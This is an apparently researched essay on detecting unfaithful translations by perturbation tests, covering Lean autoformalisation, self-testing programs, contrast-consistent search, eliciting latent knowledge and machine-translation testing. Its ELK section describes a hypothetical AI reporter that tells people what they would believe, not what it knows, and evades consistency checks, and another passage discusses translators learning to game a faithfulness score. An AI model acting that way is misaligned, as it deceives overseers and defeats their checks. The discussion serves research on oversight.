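That is incorrect, because the proof uses inverses. If x and y map to the same element, then x combined with the inverse of y maps to the identity. Since the kernel is trivial, that combination must be the identity, so x = y. Without inverses, the theorem is false. For example, pairs of natural numbers form a monoid under addition, and the map (m, n) ↦ m + n respects addition. Its kernel is trivial, because m + n = 0 only when both numbers are 0. But (1, 0) and (0, 1) both map to 1, so the map is not injective.

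The translation therefore turned a true theorem into a false statement, which is error induction. A prover could use this map to refute it. A probe about the map would also expose the mistake, since the monoid version implies that the map is injective and the original theorem does not. Because every group is a monoid, any probe that mentions only groups and follows from the original theorem also follows from the translation, so it can't reveal the mistake. The wrong translation passed because the probes were poorly chosen, not because no probe could find the mistake.

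A separate check did flag the translation. It predicts which mathematical terms should appear in the Lean code, and the code contained "Monoid" where the check had predicted "Group".

### How well the method detected faults

Mohammad and Sheikh tested the method on their own benchmark, DriftBench. They report that it has 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, but the table of its contents adds up to 2,132, with 932 faithful and 1,200 unfaithful. The method detected 89.6% of the unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A language model acting as judge detected 63.3% at the same false alarm rate.

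The paper's abstract also gives a figure of 41.2% for checking only that the code is well-formed. In the results table, 41.2% is the figure for testing whether the prover can prove the statement, and checking the form alone detects 11.4%. Mohammad and Sheikh's slides agree with the table.

We can compare the detection rate for each type of mistake with the rate α predicts. If the 32 probes are split equally, eight target each type.

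| Mistake | Estimated α | Predicted detection with 8 probes | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers swapped | 0.62 | 99.96% | 94% |
| Premise dropped | 0.55 | 99.8% | 93% |
| Conclusion changed | 0.48 | 99.5% | 91% |
| Type changed | 0.31 | 94.9% | 66% |

The measured rates are lower than predicted in every row, and the gap is largest for changed types. If all 32 probes targeted changed types, as the paper assumes when it applies the theorem, the prediction would be above 99.9%. Independent timeouts would lower the 94.9% prediction only to about 93%, so they don't explain the difference. The estimates of α may be averages that include mistakes with much lower rates, or the probes may overlap.

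The scoring rule probably also contributes. The theorem assumes that one exposing probe is enough to flag a translation, but with 32 equally weighted probes, a translation with two mismatches still scores 0.94 and is accepted. If a changed type had to break at least two of its eight probes, the predicted detection rate would be 76%.

A stricter rule would produce more false alarms. At η = 0.07, the prover fails on about two of 32 probes that it should settle, even for a faithful translation. Mohammad and Sheikh trace 63% of the false alarms in a set of real translations to unfinished proof searches.

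The 89.6% may also be too high for new kinds of mistake. The benchmark's unfaithful statements come from rules that make the same four kinds of change that the probes target. These four kinds covered 94% of the mistakes that people found in a pilot study of 400 translations, but a swap made by rule may be easier to expose than a translator's own mistake.

The better evidence comes from 384 translations that an autoformaliser produced and two experts labelled. Mohammad and Sheikh report agreement on these translations as κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The method's κ with the experts was 0.77, the language model judge's was 0.58, and the experts' κ with each other was 0.81.

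For a user, the most useful figure is the share of passing translations that are unfaithful. Mohammad and Sheikh tested an autoformaliser that produced unfaithful statements 19.4% of the time. If the benchmark's detection and false alarm rates also held for this autoformaliser, about 2.5% of the translations that passed would be unfaithful.

Mei and Douglas measured this share for a different method that also needs no reference. They combine language models as judges with numerical tests and a search for empty statements, such as theorems with contradictory premises. On three labelled collections, 4.8%, 1.9% and 9.2% of the statements they accepted were wrong, compared with 15.7%, 4.4% and 14.8% when GPT-5.5 judged alone. But the combined method also flagged 45.1%, 38.4% and 14.7% of the correct statements. The share of accepted statements that are wrong also depends on how many wrong statements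 each collection contains.

### What a pass means after selection

A test score can also help choose between translations. Mohammad and Sheikh generate four candidates with the autoformaliser, score each with eight probes per type of mistake, and keep the best. If all four score below 0.78, the autoformaliser tries again after seeing a probe that exposed a mistake. They report that this lowers the share of unfaithful outputs from 19.4% to 10.3%, and to 8.7% with eight candidates. Choosing the best candidate without the second attempt lowers it to about 14%.

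Choosing a translation for its high score can improve the output, but it makes the score weaker evidence that the translation is faithful. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies the same problem in programming, where a model writes new solutions until one passes a set of tests. Drawing more solutions does not make a wrong one less likely to pass, so the wrong solutions that pass limit the procedure's accuracy however many attempts the model makes. Among models of that time, weaker ones produced more wrong solutions that passed the tests.

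The risk is greatest for statements that the translator rarely gets right. Suppose that only 1% of its candidates for some theorem are faithful, and that 97% of faithful candidates and 10.4% of wrong ones pass. Then 91% of passing candidates are wrong. With a single attempt, the user would usually see a failure, because only 11% of candidates pass. With eight attempts, there is a 62% chance that at least one passes, in which case the user receives a translation that has passed the test but is probably wrong.

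Selection also leaves behind the mistakes that the test is worst at finding. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong translations, and a probe exposes 900 of them with probability 0.5 and the other 100 with probability 0.01. Eight probes catch about 90% of the 1,000. About 92 of the roughly 96 that remain are the kind that probes rarely expose, so eight new probes would catch only about 11% of them. A tester who repeated the test might see few failures and wrongly conclude that the translations were good.

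Showing the autoformaliser a failed probe weakens the evidence further, because the autoformaliser can then change its output to pass that probe without fixing the underlying mistake. Training on the score may have a similar effect. Li and colleagues warn that a translator trained against an evaluator that accepts unfaithful statements learns to produce them. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 exploit the fact that a proof can be valid even when the translation is unfaithful, and found no evidence that they did so systematically on 303 logic problems. This is somewhat reassuring about those models, but the experiment did not train them on a faithfulness score.

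Stroebl and colleagues selected programs with one set of tests and evaluated them with a more thorough one. They point out that using the same tests for both would have hidden the problem. Similarly, a tester can select translations with probes and then ask people who know Lean to read a random sample of those selected. If they find no mistakes in 300, probably fewer than 1% of the selected translations are unfaithful, whatever the value of α.

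## Consistent mistakes that no perturbation reveals

Some mistakes pass every perturbation test because the translator makes them in every output. If a mistake alters all the outputs in the same way, they can still differ from each other exactly as they should.

A short argument shows when this happens. Let T be a faithful translator, and let s be a rule that turns one formal statement into another. Suppose that

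- the judge gives s(y) the same verdict as y, for every output y
- the relation R holds between s(y) and s(y′) exactly when it holds between y and y′, for every pair of outputs

Let S be a second translator that outputs s(T(x)) for each input x. This output gets the same verdict as T(x), and for any perturbed input x′, the relation holds between S's two outputs exactly when it holds between T's. Every check therefore gives the same result for S as for T. T passes because it is faithful, so S passes too. If s changes what the outputs mean, S is unfaithful, but no number of perturbations will reveal the mistake, so its exposure rate α is zero.

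Some rules of this kind are harmless. A translator that always writes "b < a" for "a > b", or renames every variable, changes the text of its outputs but not their meaning.

### A translator that swaps "greater than" and "less than"

Suppose a translator writes < wherever it should write >, and the reverse, but is otherwise perfect. It translates the step "a > b and b > c, so a > c" like this:

```
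theorem swapped :
  ∀ (a b c : ℝ) (p : a < b) (q : b < c), a < c := by sorry
```

This statement differs from the correct one, but it is also true. When the step ends "so c > a" instead, the translator writes c < a as the conclusion, and the numbers 1, 2 and 3 are a counterexample. The prover proves the first output and refutes the second, as it would for a faithful translator. Cornish and colleagues call this pair of results "faithfulness", though they warn that the name is only suggestive.

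More steps of the same kind would not help. For real numbers, a > b exactly when −a < −b, so the swapped statement is true of a, b and c exactly when the correct one is true of −a, −b and −c. Both statements cover all real numbers, so they are either both true or both false. Addition makes no difference, because −(a + b) = (−a) + (−b), so the step "a > b, so a + c > b + c" is still valid after the swap.

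Swapping the comparison signs can change whether a step is true if the step contains fixed numbers. If a step contains only variables, addition, comparisons and fixed numbers, the swap has the same effect on its truth as changing the sign of every fixed number. So "2 > 1" becomes false, just as "−2 > −1" is false. The valid step "a > b + 1 and b > c, so a > c" becomes invalid, because the same step with b − 1 has a counterexample at a = 0, b = 0.5 and c = 0.2. But "a > 3 and b > a, so b > 3" stays valid after the swap, because it is also valid with −3.

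Multiplication can also expose the swap, but doesn't always. "a > 0 and b > 0, so ab > 0" becomes false, since two negative numbers have a positive product. But the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1 becomes the claim that the polynomial is at most 0 for every x ≤ −1, which is also true because the polynomial factors as (x − 1)²(x + 1).

A benchmark of ordinary school and competition mathematics would probably reveal this translator's mistake, because many of the benchmark's steps compare particular numbers. But a tester who used only steps written with letters, like the one about a, b and c, could try thousands without finding the mistake.

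Looking for the edit in the output can also catch the swapping translator, depending on what the tester looks for. When Gui and colleagues change ≤ to ≥ in a proof, they expect ≥ in the Lean code. The swapping translator would write ≤, and they would label the output as reverted. This works because the labeller already knows that ≥ in the text should be ≥ in Lean. If the tester required only that the two outputs differ in that one sign, the translator would pass.

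### What an anchor has to do

An *anchor* is an input whose correct output the tester knows independently and which rules out a consistent mistake. "2 > 1" is an anchor against the swap. The tester knows it is true, but the translator turns it into 2 < 1, which a prover can refute.

An input can serve as an anchor only if the tester knows the right answer and the mistake would change the result that the tester checks. "0 ≥ 0" is as certain as "2 > 1", but it is true in either direction, so it would not expose the swap.

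An obvious anchor can fail to expose a consistent mistake. Suppose a translator writes −i wherever a text has i, the square root of −1. The equation "i² = −1" doesn't reveal the mistake, because (−i)² is also −1. Every other true equation built from i and whole numbers by addition and multiplication also remains true when −i replaces i. "The imaginary part of i is 1" does reveal the mistake, because the imaginary part of −i is −1.

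Some consistent mistakes can't be detected from any verdict. In the projective plane, a version of plane geometry in which parallel lines also meet, swapping the words "point" and "line" turns every theorem about which points lie on which lines into another theorem. For example, "any two points lie on exactly one line" becomes "any two lines meet at exactly one point", and both are true. A translator that swapped the two words would get the right verdict on every statement of this kind, so the tester would have to look for the word "line" in the output to find the mistake.

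An anchor that catches one mistake may miss another. "9 is odd" exposes a translator that writes "prime" for "odd", but "2 > 1" doesn't, because that translator handles it correctly. The tester therefore has to know which consistent mistakes the other checks would miss, and nobody has a complete list of these for translation into Lean.

### Programs that test themselves

For some numerical programs, mathematicians do have such a list. In *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1993), Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed how to test a program by comparing its own answers with each other. Warmbrand's *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (2003) explains that they didn't compare the program with a second one written for the same purpose because both may contain a mistake that programmers commonly make. A self-tester also has to do its own work faster than any correct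 program for the function, so it can't simply recompute the answers.

The best-known part of this work is a test of whether a function is *linear*, which means that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. For example, multiplying by 3 is linear. The inputs and outputs can be numbers modulo a prime p, where only the remainder after dividing by p counts, but they can also come from other groups. The test has three steps:

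1. Choose x and y at random, with every input equally likely.
2. Run the program on x, y and x + y.
3. Accept if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and reject otherwise.

Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing*, proves two facts about it. If f is linear, the test always accepts. If the closest linear function differs from f on a share δ of the inputs, the test rejects with probability at least

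min(δ/2, 1/6)

The tester can repeat the test to make a wrong acceptance as unlikely as they want. This guarantee covers every possible program, including ones with mistakes that nobody has thought of.

A weaker version has a short proof. Let h be the linear function closest to f. The check fails whenever f and h differ at exactly one of the three points, because h satisfies the equation and changing one value breaks it. They differ at x with probability δ. They differ at both x and y with probability δ², and at both x and x + y with probability δ², so they differ at x alone with probability at least δ − 2δ². The same holds for y and for x + y, which gives a rejection probability of at least 3δ − 6δ². For a program 10% away from the nearest linear function, this is 24%, so 17 checks reduce the chance of missing the fault to below 1%. But this bound is zero when δ is one half, so it gives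 no guarantee for programs far from linear.

Goldreich's proof covers those programs by constructing a corrected version of f. Suppose the test rejects f with some probability ρ below 1/6. For a given x, each y gives an estimate, f(x + y) − f(y), of what the value at x should be. If f were linear, all the estimates would agree. Let φ(x) be the most common estimate. Goldreich shows that φ differs from f on at most a fraction 2ρ of the inputs, and that for every x, at least 1 − 2ρ of the estimates, or more than two thirds, equal φ(x).

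We still have to show that φ is linear. Take any x and y, and choose r at random. Then f(x + r) − f(r) is a vote on the value at x, f(r) − f(r − y) is a vote on the value at y, and f(x + r) − f(r − y) is a vote on the value at x + y. Each vote differs from φ with probability less than 1/3, so for at least one r all three agree with φ. The first two votes add up to the third, so φ(x) + φ(y) = φ(x + y). The original program is therefore within 2ρ of a linear function, so δ is at most 2ρ.

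The exact rejection rate is harder to find. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues report in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* that the first published analysis guaranteed a rate of at least 2δ/9. Later results guarantee at least 2/9 whenever δ is 1/4 or more, and an example by Coppersmith shows that this can't be improved for groups in general. A program that rounds each number modulo 81 to the nearest multiple of 3 has exactly this rate. It differs from every linear function on at least two thirds of the inputs but fails only two checks in nine, when x and y are both one more than a multiple of 3 or both one less. The share of failed checks can therefore be much smaller than the share of wrong answers.

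### Why a linear program still needs a known value

The linearity test shows that a program is close to some linear function, but not which one. Suppose a program should return 3x modulo 101 but returns 5x modulo 101. It passes every check, because 5(x + y) = 5x + 5y. A program that always returns 0 would also pass.

Knowing that the correct answer for x = 1 is 3 is enough to reveal the mistake, because this program returns 5. Modulo a prime, every linear function has the form cx, so its value at any x other than 0 determines c. The value at x = 0 doesn't help, because every linear function returns 0 there. If the modulus isn't prime, a known value at a nonzero x may not reveal the mistake either. Modulo 12, for example, 3 × 6 and 5 × 6 both leave a remainder of 6, so the known value at x = 6 would not reveal it.

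If the function has several inputs, the tester needs more known values. A linear function of three numbers has the form c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃, and passing the linearity test doesn't determine any of the coefficients. Known values at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) determine all three, whereas three known values at (1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0) determine only c₁.

A single anchor can also miss a wrong program. One that returns 3 when x is 1 and 5x everywhere else would pass the anchor, and the linearity test would rarely catch it, because only about 3% of checks involve the number 1. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld use the known value to check all the inputs. In what Warmbrand calls the neighbour test, the tester chooses a random z and checks that the answer for z + 1 is the answer for z plus a known amount, here 3. A program that returns 5x almost everywhere fails this test nearly every time.

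Warmbrand gives the full procedure for testing multiplication modulo a given number. With a 1% risk of a wrong result, the tester needs about 6,900 linearity checks and 192 neighbour checks. It then passes programs that are wrong on at most one input in 864 and fails those that are wrong on at least one in 16. Programs in between may pass or fail.

The user can even use a program that passes to correct its own remaining errors. To find the value at x, the user chooses a random r and adds the program's answers for r and x − r. If the program is right on at least four fifths of inputs, both answers are right at least three fifths of the time, so after enough repetitions with new values of r, the most common total is almost certainly correct. But this procedure doesn't fix a consistent mistake, because if a program wrongly returns 5x for every x, every total is also 5x.

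Ordinary multiplication seems to be an exception, because its self-tester has no neighbour test. Suppose a program should multiply numbers from 0 to 15 by 3. The tester picks 9 and 10, which sum to 19, or 16 + 3. It then checks whether the program's answers for 9 and 10 add up to its answer for 3 plus 3 × 16. The correct program passes, because 27 + 30 = 9 + 48. A program that returns 5x fails, because 45 + 50 is 95 and 15 + 48 is 63. Warmbrand attributes the missing neighbour test to the integers having no finite subgroups. The term 3 × 16 contains the correct multiplier, so the anchor is already part of the check. This term appears whenever the sum reaches 16, which happens in nearly half of the random pairs.

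These guarantees depend on being able to add inputs and outputs, and to write any input as the sum of two random ones. English sentences and Lean statements can't be added, so the proof doesn't carry over to translation. A translator that passes many relation tests may be close to a faithful one, but no theorem guarantees it.

### Looking for truth through consistency

Researchers ran into the same limit when they tried to find out what a language model "knows" without labelled answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search*, based on the idea that truth has a structure few other features of a model share, because a statement and its negation can't both be true.

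The method turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both, and a small classifier looks at the numbers the model computes internally, called activations. The classifier gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version. Training makes this quantity as small as possible, added up over all the questions:

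[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the classifier from assigning 50% to everything. Before training, the method rescales the activations for each kind of text to remove the difference caused by one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No".

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can meet this requirement. For any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, a classifier can set p⁺ to h and p⁻ to 1 − h. The two always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms are zero and the classifier gets a perfect score by outputting h.

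Their second theorem is a version of the symmetry argument for a corrected formula that treats high and low probabilities alike. If a classifier gives the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ for a question, replacing them with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ reverses its answer but leaves the score unchanged. This holds for each question separately, so reversing the answers to any set of questions doesn't change the total score.

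Burns and colleagues did have an anchor, but it was too weak to prevent this. A classifier that reports falsehood meets their requirement as well as one that reports truth, so they assumed that they could tell which was which. In the experiments, they chose the direction that agreed with more than half of the known answers. That rules out a classifier that reverses every answer, but not the many that reverse only some answers or follow an unrelated feature.

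The theorems show only that such classifiers exist. Training might never find them, and a simple classifier might be unable to represent them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method learns in practice. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. In many of the 50 training runs, the classifier learned to identify the added word perfectly.

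In a more realistic experiment, the prompt introduced a character called Alice and stated her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The classifiers learned Alice's opinion instead of the one expressed in the review. For a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. In another experiment, the prompt gave only a general description of Alice's views on one topic, and almost half of the classifiers still learned her opinion on that topic.

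Simple statistical methods with no consistency requirement gave similar results. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that one of them, which looks only for the direction in which the activations vary most, was about 97 to 98% as effective as contrast-consistent search in the original experiments. This suggests that the original method succeeded mostly because truth was a prominent feature of those prompts, and that the consistency requirement contributed little. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise says that contrast-consistent search implicitly assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left after rescaling.

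The models in these experiments date from 2020 to 2022, so the measured accuracies are now mainly of historical interest, but the theorems do not depend on the model. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what it predicts some character would believe.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had described a similar problem two years earlier in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, works out what will happen and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers people's questions about what the predictor has worked out. The important question is whether the diamond is still there, because a thief might steal it and make the camera show a false picture.

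The reporter could work in two ways. A *direct translator* takes the predictor's own account of the situation and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Their answers to "Is the diamond still in the vault?" differ in one case:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
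|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can train the reporter only on cases where they are confident of the answer, such as the first two. Both reporters get these intended anchors right, so the anchors can't distinguish between them. In the third case the reporters disagree, but people would label it wrongly. If a case like that entered the training data with the wrong label, training would favour the human simulator.

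One proposal in the report is to compare the reporter's answers across different inputs. Someone might find two situations with nearly identical actions, where a person could see the tampering in one but not the other. A human simulator would report tampering only in the first, which would look suspicious. This is close to a perturbation test and would catch a simulator that considered each case on its own.

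Christiano and colleagues then describe a reporter that it would not catch, which gives whatever answers look consistent under the checks a person can apply. They suspect that a false but consistent set of answers always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They also think that finding such answers would sometimes take less computation than translating directly, especially if the predictor's account of the world is very complicated. But they call the argument far from watertight and think some consistency check might exist that makes honest answers much easier to produce.

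The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discuss rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. A direct translator should respond to such changes, while a human simulator responds only if they affect the video. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would think compatible with the video. Its answers change when the state changes, so it passes, but the changes have nothing to do with where the diamond is. A tester therefore has to know how the answer should change, not only that it should.

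Testers could also try to create a better anchor. If they staged a theft and faked the video, they would know that the correct answer was "no", while a simple human simulator would answer "yes". This would rule out that simulator, but not one that predicted the beliefs of a person who knew about staged thefts. Such a reporter would pass the new anchor and could still be wrong about a theft that nobody had staged.

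### Quine and Putnam on translation

Philosophers have asked whether any evidence could rule out every alternative translation of a human language. In *Word and Object* (1960), Willard Van Orman Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", because the two are always found together. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one relies on a translation of "same", which the linguist can adjust to fit either answer. Quine concluded that incompatible translations can fit all the evidence, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), has the same form as the symmetry argument. Suppose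 we pair each object with a different one, let each name refer to the partner of its usual object, and let each predicate apply to the partners of the things it usually describes. Every sentence then keeps its truth value, so the truth of our sentences can't determine what our words refer to. A common reply is that causes determine reference, so "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not their partners, led people to use the word. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted like any other. David Lewis objected in 1984 that the causal link itself fixes the reference, and that this link exists however anyone interprets the sentence describing it.

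## Perturbing sentences in translation between human languages

No program can prove or disprove that a French sentence means the same as an English one. A tester can still edit a sentence, translate both versions and compare the results, but the test becomes less exact. The expected relation between the two translations is only a rule of thumb, because most sentences have several correct translations and a translator may reasonably choose a different one after a small edit. The verdict is also approximate, since it usually comes from a language model or a program that measures how similar two sentences are.

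When Lean checks the proofs, the test never flags a faithful translation as wrong, as long as the tester knows which inputs are valid. A test between human languages can flag a faithful translation even when the tester has made no mistake, so researchers report the *precision* of these tests, the share of reported failures that people confirm as translation errors.

### Three relations and the correct translations that break them

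Replacing one word in a sentence with another of the same kind should not change the structure of the translation. He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, built a test on this assumption. It uses the language model BERT to find replacements for a noun or adjective, then uses a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to compare the structures of the translations. Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, as well as the version with "cute people". But with "tall people", the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall".

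The parser prevents a false alarm when a translator puts "on Friday" at the start of one sentence and at the end of the other, which changes the text a lot but not the meaning. False alarms can still occur when two correct translations have different structures. For example, "she is happy" is "elle est heureuse" in French, but "she is hungry" is "elle a faim", literally "she has hunger".

A tester can also keep a phrase and change its surroundings. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (He, Meister and Su, 2020) assumes that a noun phrase should have similar translations in different contexts. Its tool, Purity, translates a phrase on its own and within a longer text, then counts the words of the first translation that are missing from the second. Bing translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" into Chinese correctly, but its translation of "Holmes in a movie based on Bad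 Blood" meant that Holmes' blood becomes bad.

He and colleagues tested translation into Chinese, where nouns and adjectives don't change their endings as they do in German. "A friendly young doctor" is "ein freundlicher junger Arzt", but "I met a friendly young doctor" is "ich traf einen freundlichen jungen Arzt". Three of the phrase's four words are missing from the sentence, although both translations are correct. Purity can also miss errors because it ignores word order and doesn't detect words the translator adds to the longer text, unless that text is itself the shorter half of another pair.

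Both of these tests look for an unwanted change. In 2020, Gupta and colleagues tested for the opposite fault, *pathological invariance*, where two sentences with different meanings have the same translation. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) explains that the tester replaces a word with one that isn't a synonym, or removes a meaningful phrase, and expects the translation to change.

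Perturbing the source sentence might have helped a family in an example from He and colleagues. The German website of Zurich Zoo offered children up to 15 free entry on their birthday. Google Translate left out "on their birthday", and the zoo refused free entry to a 14-year-old who had come on another day. If a tester had removed the birthday condition from the German sentence, the English translation would probably have stayed the same, revealing the omission.

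A correct translator can break this relation as well. "I saw his brother" and "I saw her brother" both translate to "j'ai vu son frère", because French "son" agrees with the brother, not with the person whose brother he is.

### How often the alarms were right

The 2019 test used 200 English sentences. When He and colleagues looked only at the edited sentence whose translation differed most in structure, 69.5% of the reports for Google Translate and 70% of those for Bing contained a real error. Purity had higher precision on the same 200 sentences, at 79.3% for Google and 78.3% for Bing, and found 123 and 142 wrong translations, respectively. Shao and colleagues report that pathological invariance found only about 100 errors with more than 10,000 edited sentences.

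Shao and colleagues also checked some of these methods by hand, using a different translation system. Structure-invariant testing had a precision of 70% on business news and 75% on political news, close to the original figures, although the samples contained only 27 and 16 reports. For TransRepair, another method that replaces single words, precision depended on how the program measured similarity. It was 59% with the strictest measure, under which TransRepair reported 55% of the edited sentences, and 78% with the most lenient, under which it reported 44%.

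The choice of which word to replace also matters. In a sentence about something that happened "eight years ago", replacing "eight" with "three" or "five" has little effect on the rest of the translation, so passing the test is weak evidence that the translation is faithful. Shao and colleagues used the translator's internal calculations to find words that were more likely to cause errors. Choosing words this way increased the share of edited sentences that structure-invariant testing reported from about 9% to between 13 and 15%, with similar precision.

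All these figures come from older translation systems, and they don't apply to better ones even if the test stays the same. Suppose a test flags 80% of wrong translations and 5% of correct ones. If 15% of the translations are wrong, about 74% of the flagged translations are actually wrong. If only 2% of the translations are wrong, that share drops to about 25%.

Comparable figures for language-model translators are hard to find. *LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool for testing language models with 36 of the 191 relations its authors have collected, and calls this kind of testing "still unexpectedly underexplored". Random variation in a language model's output can also cause false alarms, as in Gui and colleagues' experiment with paraphrases.

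The three relations would mostly miss the mistakes found in the most relevant recent results. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) tested ten translation systems on film and television dialogue in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. A language model judged each translation against a list of requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro met about 90% of them, and Tiny Aya, a small language model, met 44%. Every system did worse on tone and intent than on literal meaning, and worse still on social conventions such as forms of politeness. If a translation is too cold, it will usually still be too cold after one word of the source sentence is changed, so comparing the two versions would not reveal the mistake.

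### Should a translator repair a scrambled sentence?

A tester can't say how scrambling a sentence should affect its translation without knowing what the translation is for. Suppose someone reverses the order of the words in "Tom said he couldn't find a decent place to live". If the scrambling is an accident, the user probably wants a normal sentence in the other language. But a language learner who wants to see their own mistakes needs a translation that keeps them.

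Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Sometimes We Want Translationese*, measured how translation systems handle sentences with scrambled word order. They call a system *robust* if it translates the scrambled sentence as though the words were still in their original order, and *faithful* if it carries the disorder over into the translation. They reordered English sentences in 16 ways without adding or removing words. Four of these treat the sentence as a plain list of words, for instance by reversing it. Eight move words according to their part of speech, such as swapping the nouns, and four rearrange the sentence's grammatical tree. Freely available models from the OPUS project then translated the reordered sentences into German, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese.

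Parthasarathi and colleagues needed reference translations to measure both robustness and faithfulness. Their main measure was BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many short runs of words two texts share. For robustness, they compared the output with a reference translation of the original sentence. For faithfulness, they compared it with the same reference, scrambled in the same way as the source sentence.

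In every language and for every kind of scrambling, the systems were on average more robust than faithful. They were most robust when only words such as "and", "of" and "the" were moved, and most faithful when the whole sentence was reversed. Robustness correlated with ordinary translation quality, so the systems tended to repair the sentences they had translated best before scrambling. Robustness was highest for Japanese, but this may be because its scrambled sentences stayed closer to the originals.

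The robustness scores are better evidence than the faithfulness scores. A random shuffle of a German reference will rarely put its words in the same order as a random shuffle of the English, so even a word-for-word translation would get a low faithfulness score. BLEU can also mislead for normal sentences. The Italian translation of "What did you do this morning?" scored 0, while the translation of "What this do you morning did?" scored 1. The first translation may have been good Italian that used different words from the reference.

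Some reorderings produce a grammatical sentence with a new meaning. Swapping the nouns in "the dog bit the man" gives "the man bit the dog", which is unusual but clear. A translator that restores the original meaning has made a mistake for almost any purpose. This mistake corresponds to silent correction in mathematics.

Users can state the purpose in a language model's instructions, as Cornish and colleagues did when they told the general-purpose models not to correct mistakes. Instructions can make a large difference. On a set of difficult dialogues, Haznitrama and Oh found that seven models met 36.4% of the requirements when they were told only to translate, and 51.3% when they were also given a description of the situation, told to attend to tone and purpose, and given an explanation of relevant cultural differences. A test result for a language model therefore applies to the model together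 with its instructions.

### Finding hallucinations and doubtful words

A few spelling mistakes in the source should have little effect on its translation. If the whole output changes, the system has probably produced a *hallucination*, which in its most severe form has almost nothing to do with the source. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) describe a system that translated a passage about the organisation Republicans Abroad well into Chinese but, when the passage was missing a few letters, produced a text about administrators' right to delete comments.

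To collect such cases, Xu and colleagues started with 50,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. They removed random letters from the English, capitalised random words, or put an extra word or punctuation mark at the beginning. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it met three conditions:

- the translation of the unedited sentence was reasonably close to the reference, with a BLEU score above 0.3
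- the new translation had almost nothing in common with the old one, with a score below 0.03
- the new translation was not mostly a copy of the English

This produced 623 hallucinations from missing letters, 270 from capitals and 1,307 from additions at the beginning. The conditions exclude milder cases where only part of the translation is wrong. They also exclude sentences that the system translated badly before the edit, which is why the method needs the reference.

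Xu and colleagues then used these pairs to look for signs of hallucination inside the translation model. They estimated how much each source word contributed to each word of the output. In hallucinations, most of the contribution came from a few source words, often near the start of the sentence, and this pattern changed little from one output word to the next. The source's total contribution was slightly higher than in normal translations, contrary to an earlier theory that hallucinating models rely too little on the source. A detector based on these signs also worked on hallucinations in unedited text, and they report that it beat detectors based on quality scores or on large pretrained models. The detector requires access to the translation model's internal calculations.

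*Perturbation-based QE* (Dinh and Niehues, 2023) needs only the translations. It looks for individual words that the translator may have got wrong, and assumes that a translated word is unreliable if it depends on too many parts of the source. In one example, the system translated "spring" in "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988" as "Quelle", the German word for a spring of water. The person's name should not affect what "spring" means, but replacing "John" with "He" or "Sam" changed the translation to "Frühjahr", the season, while "James" and "David" left it as "Quelle".

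For English and German, the method works like this:

1. Replace one noun, verb, adjective, adverb or pronoun at a time with each of 30 alternatives that a language model suggests.
2. Translate all the versions and line them up with the original translation.
3. If a translated word is the same in more than 95% of the versions, the replaced word has no influence on it. If more than 90% of the versions are different from each other at that point, the word is simply the translation of the replaced word. Anything in between counts as influence.
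4. Mark a translated word as bad if more than two source words influence it, apart from the one it translates.

Four other source words influenced "Quelle", so the method marked it as bad. A sentence with six replaceable words needs 180 extra translations.

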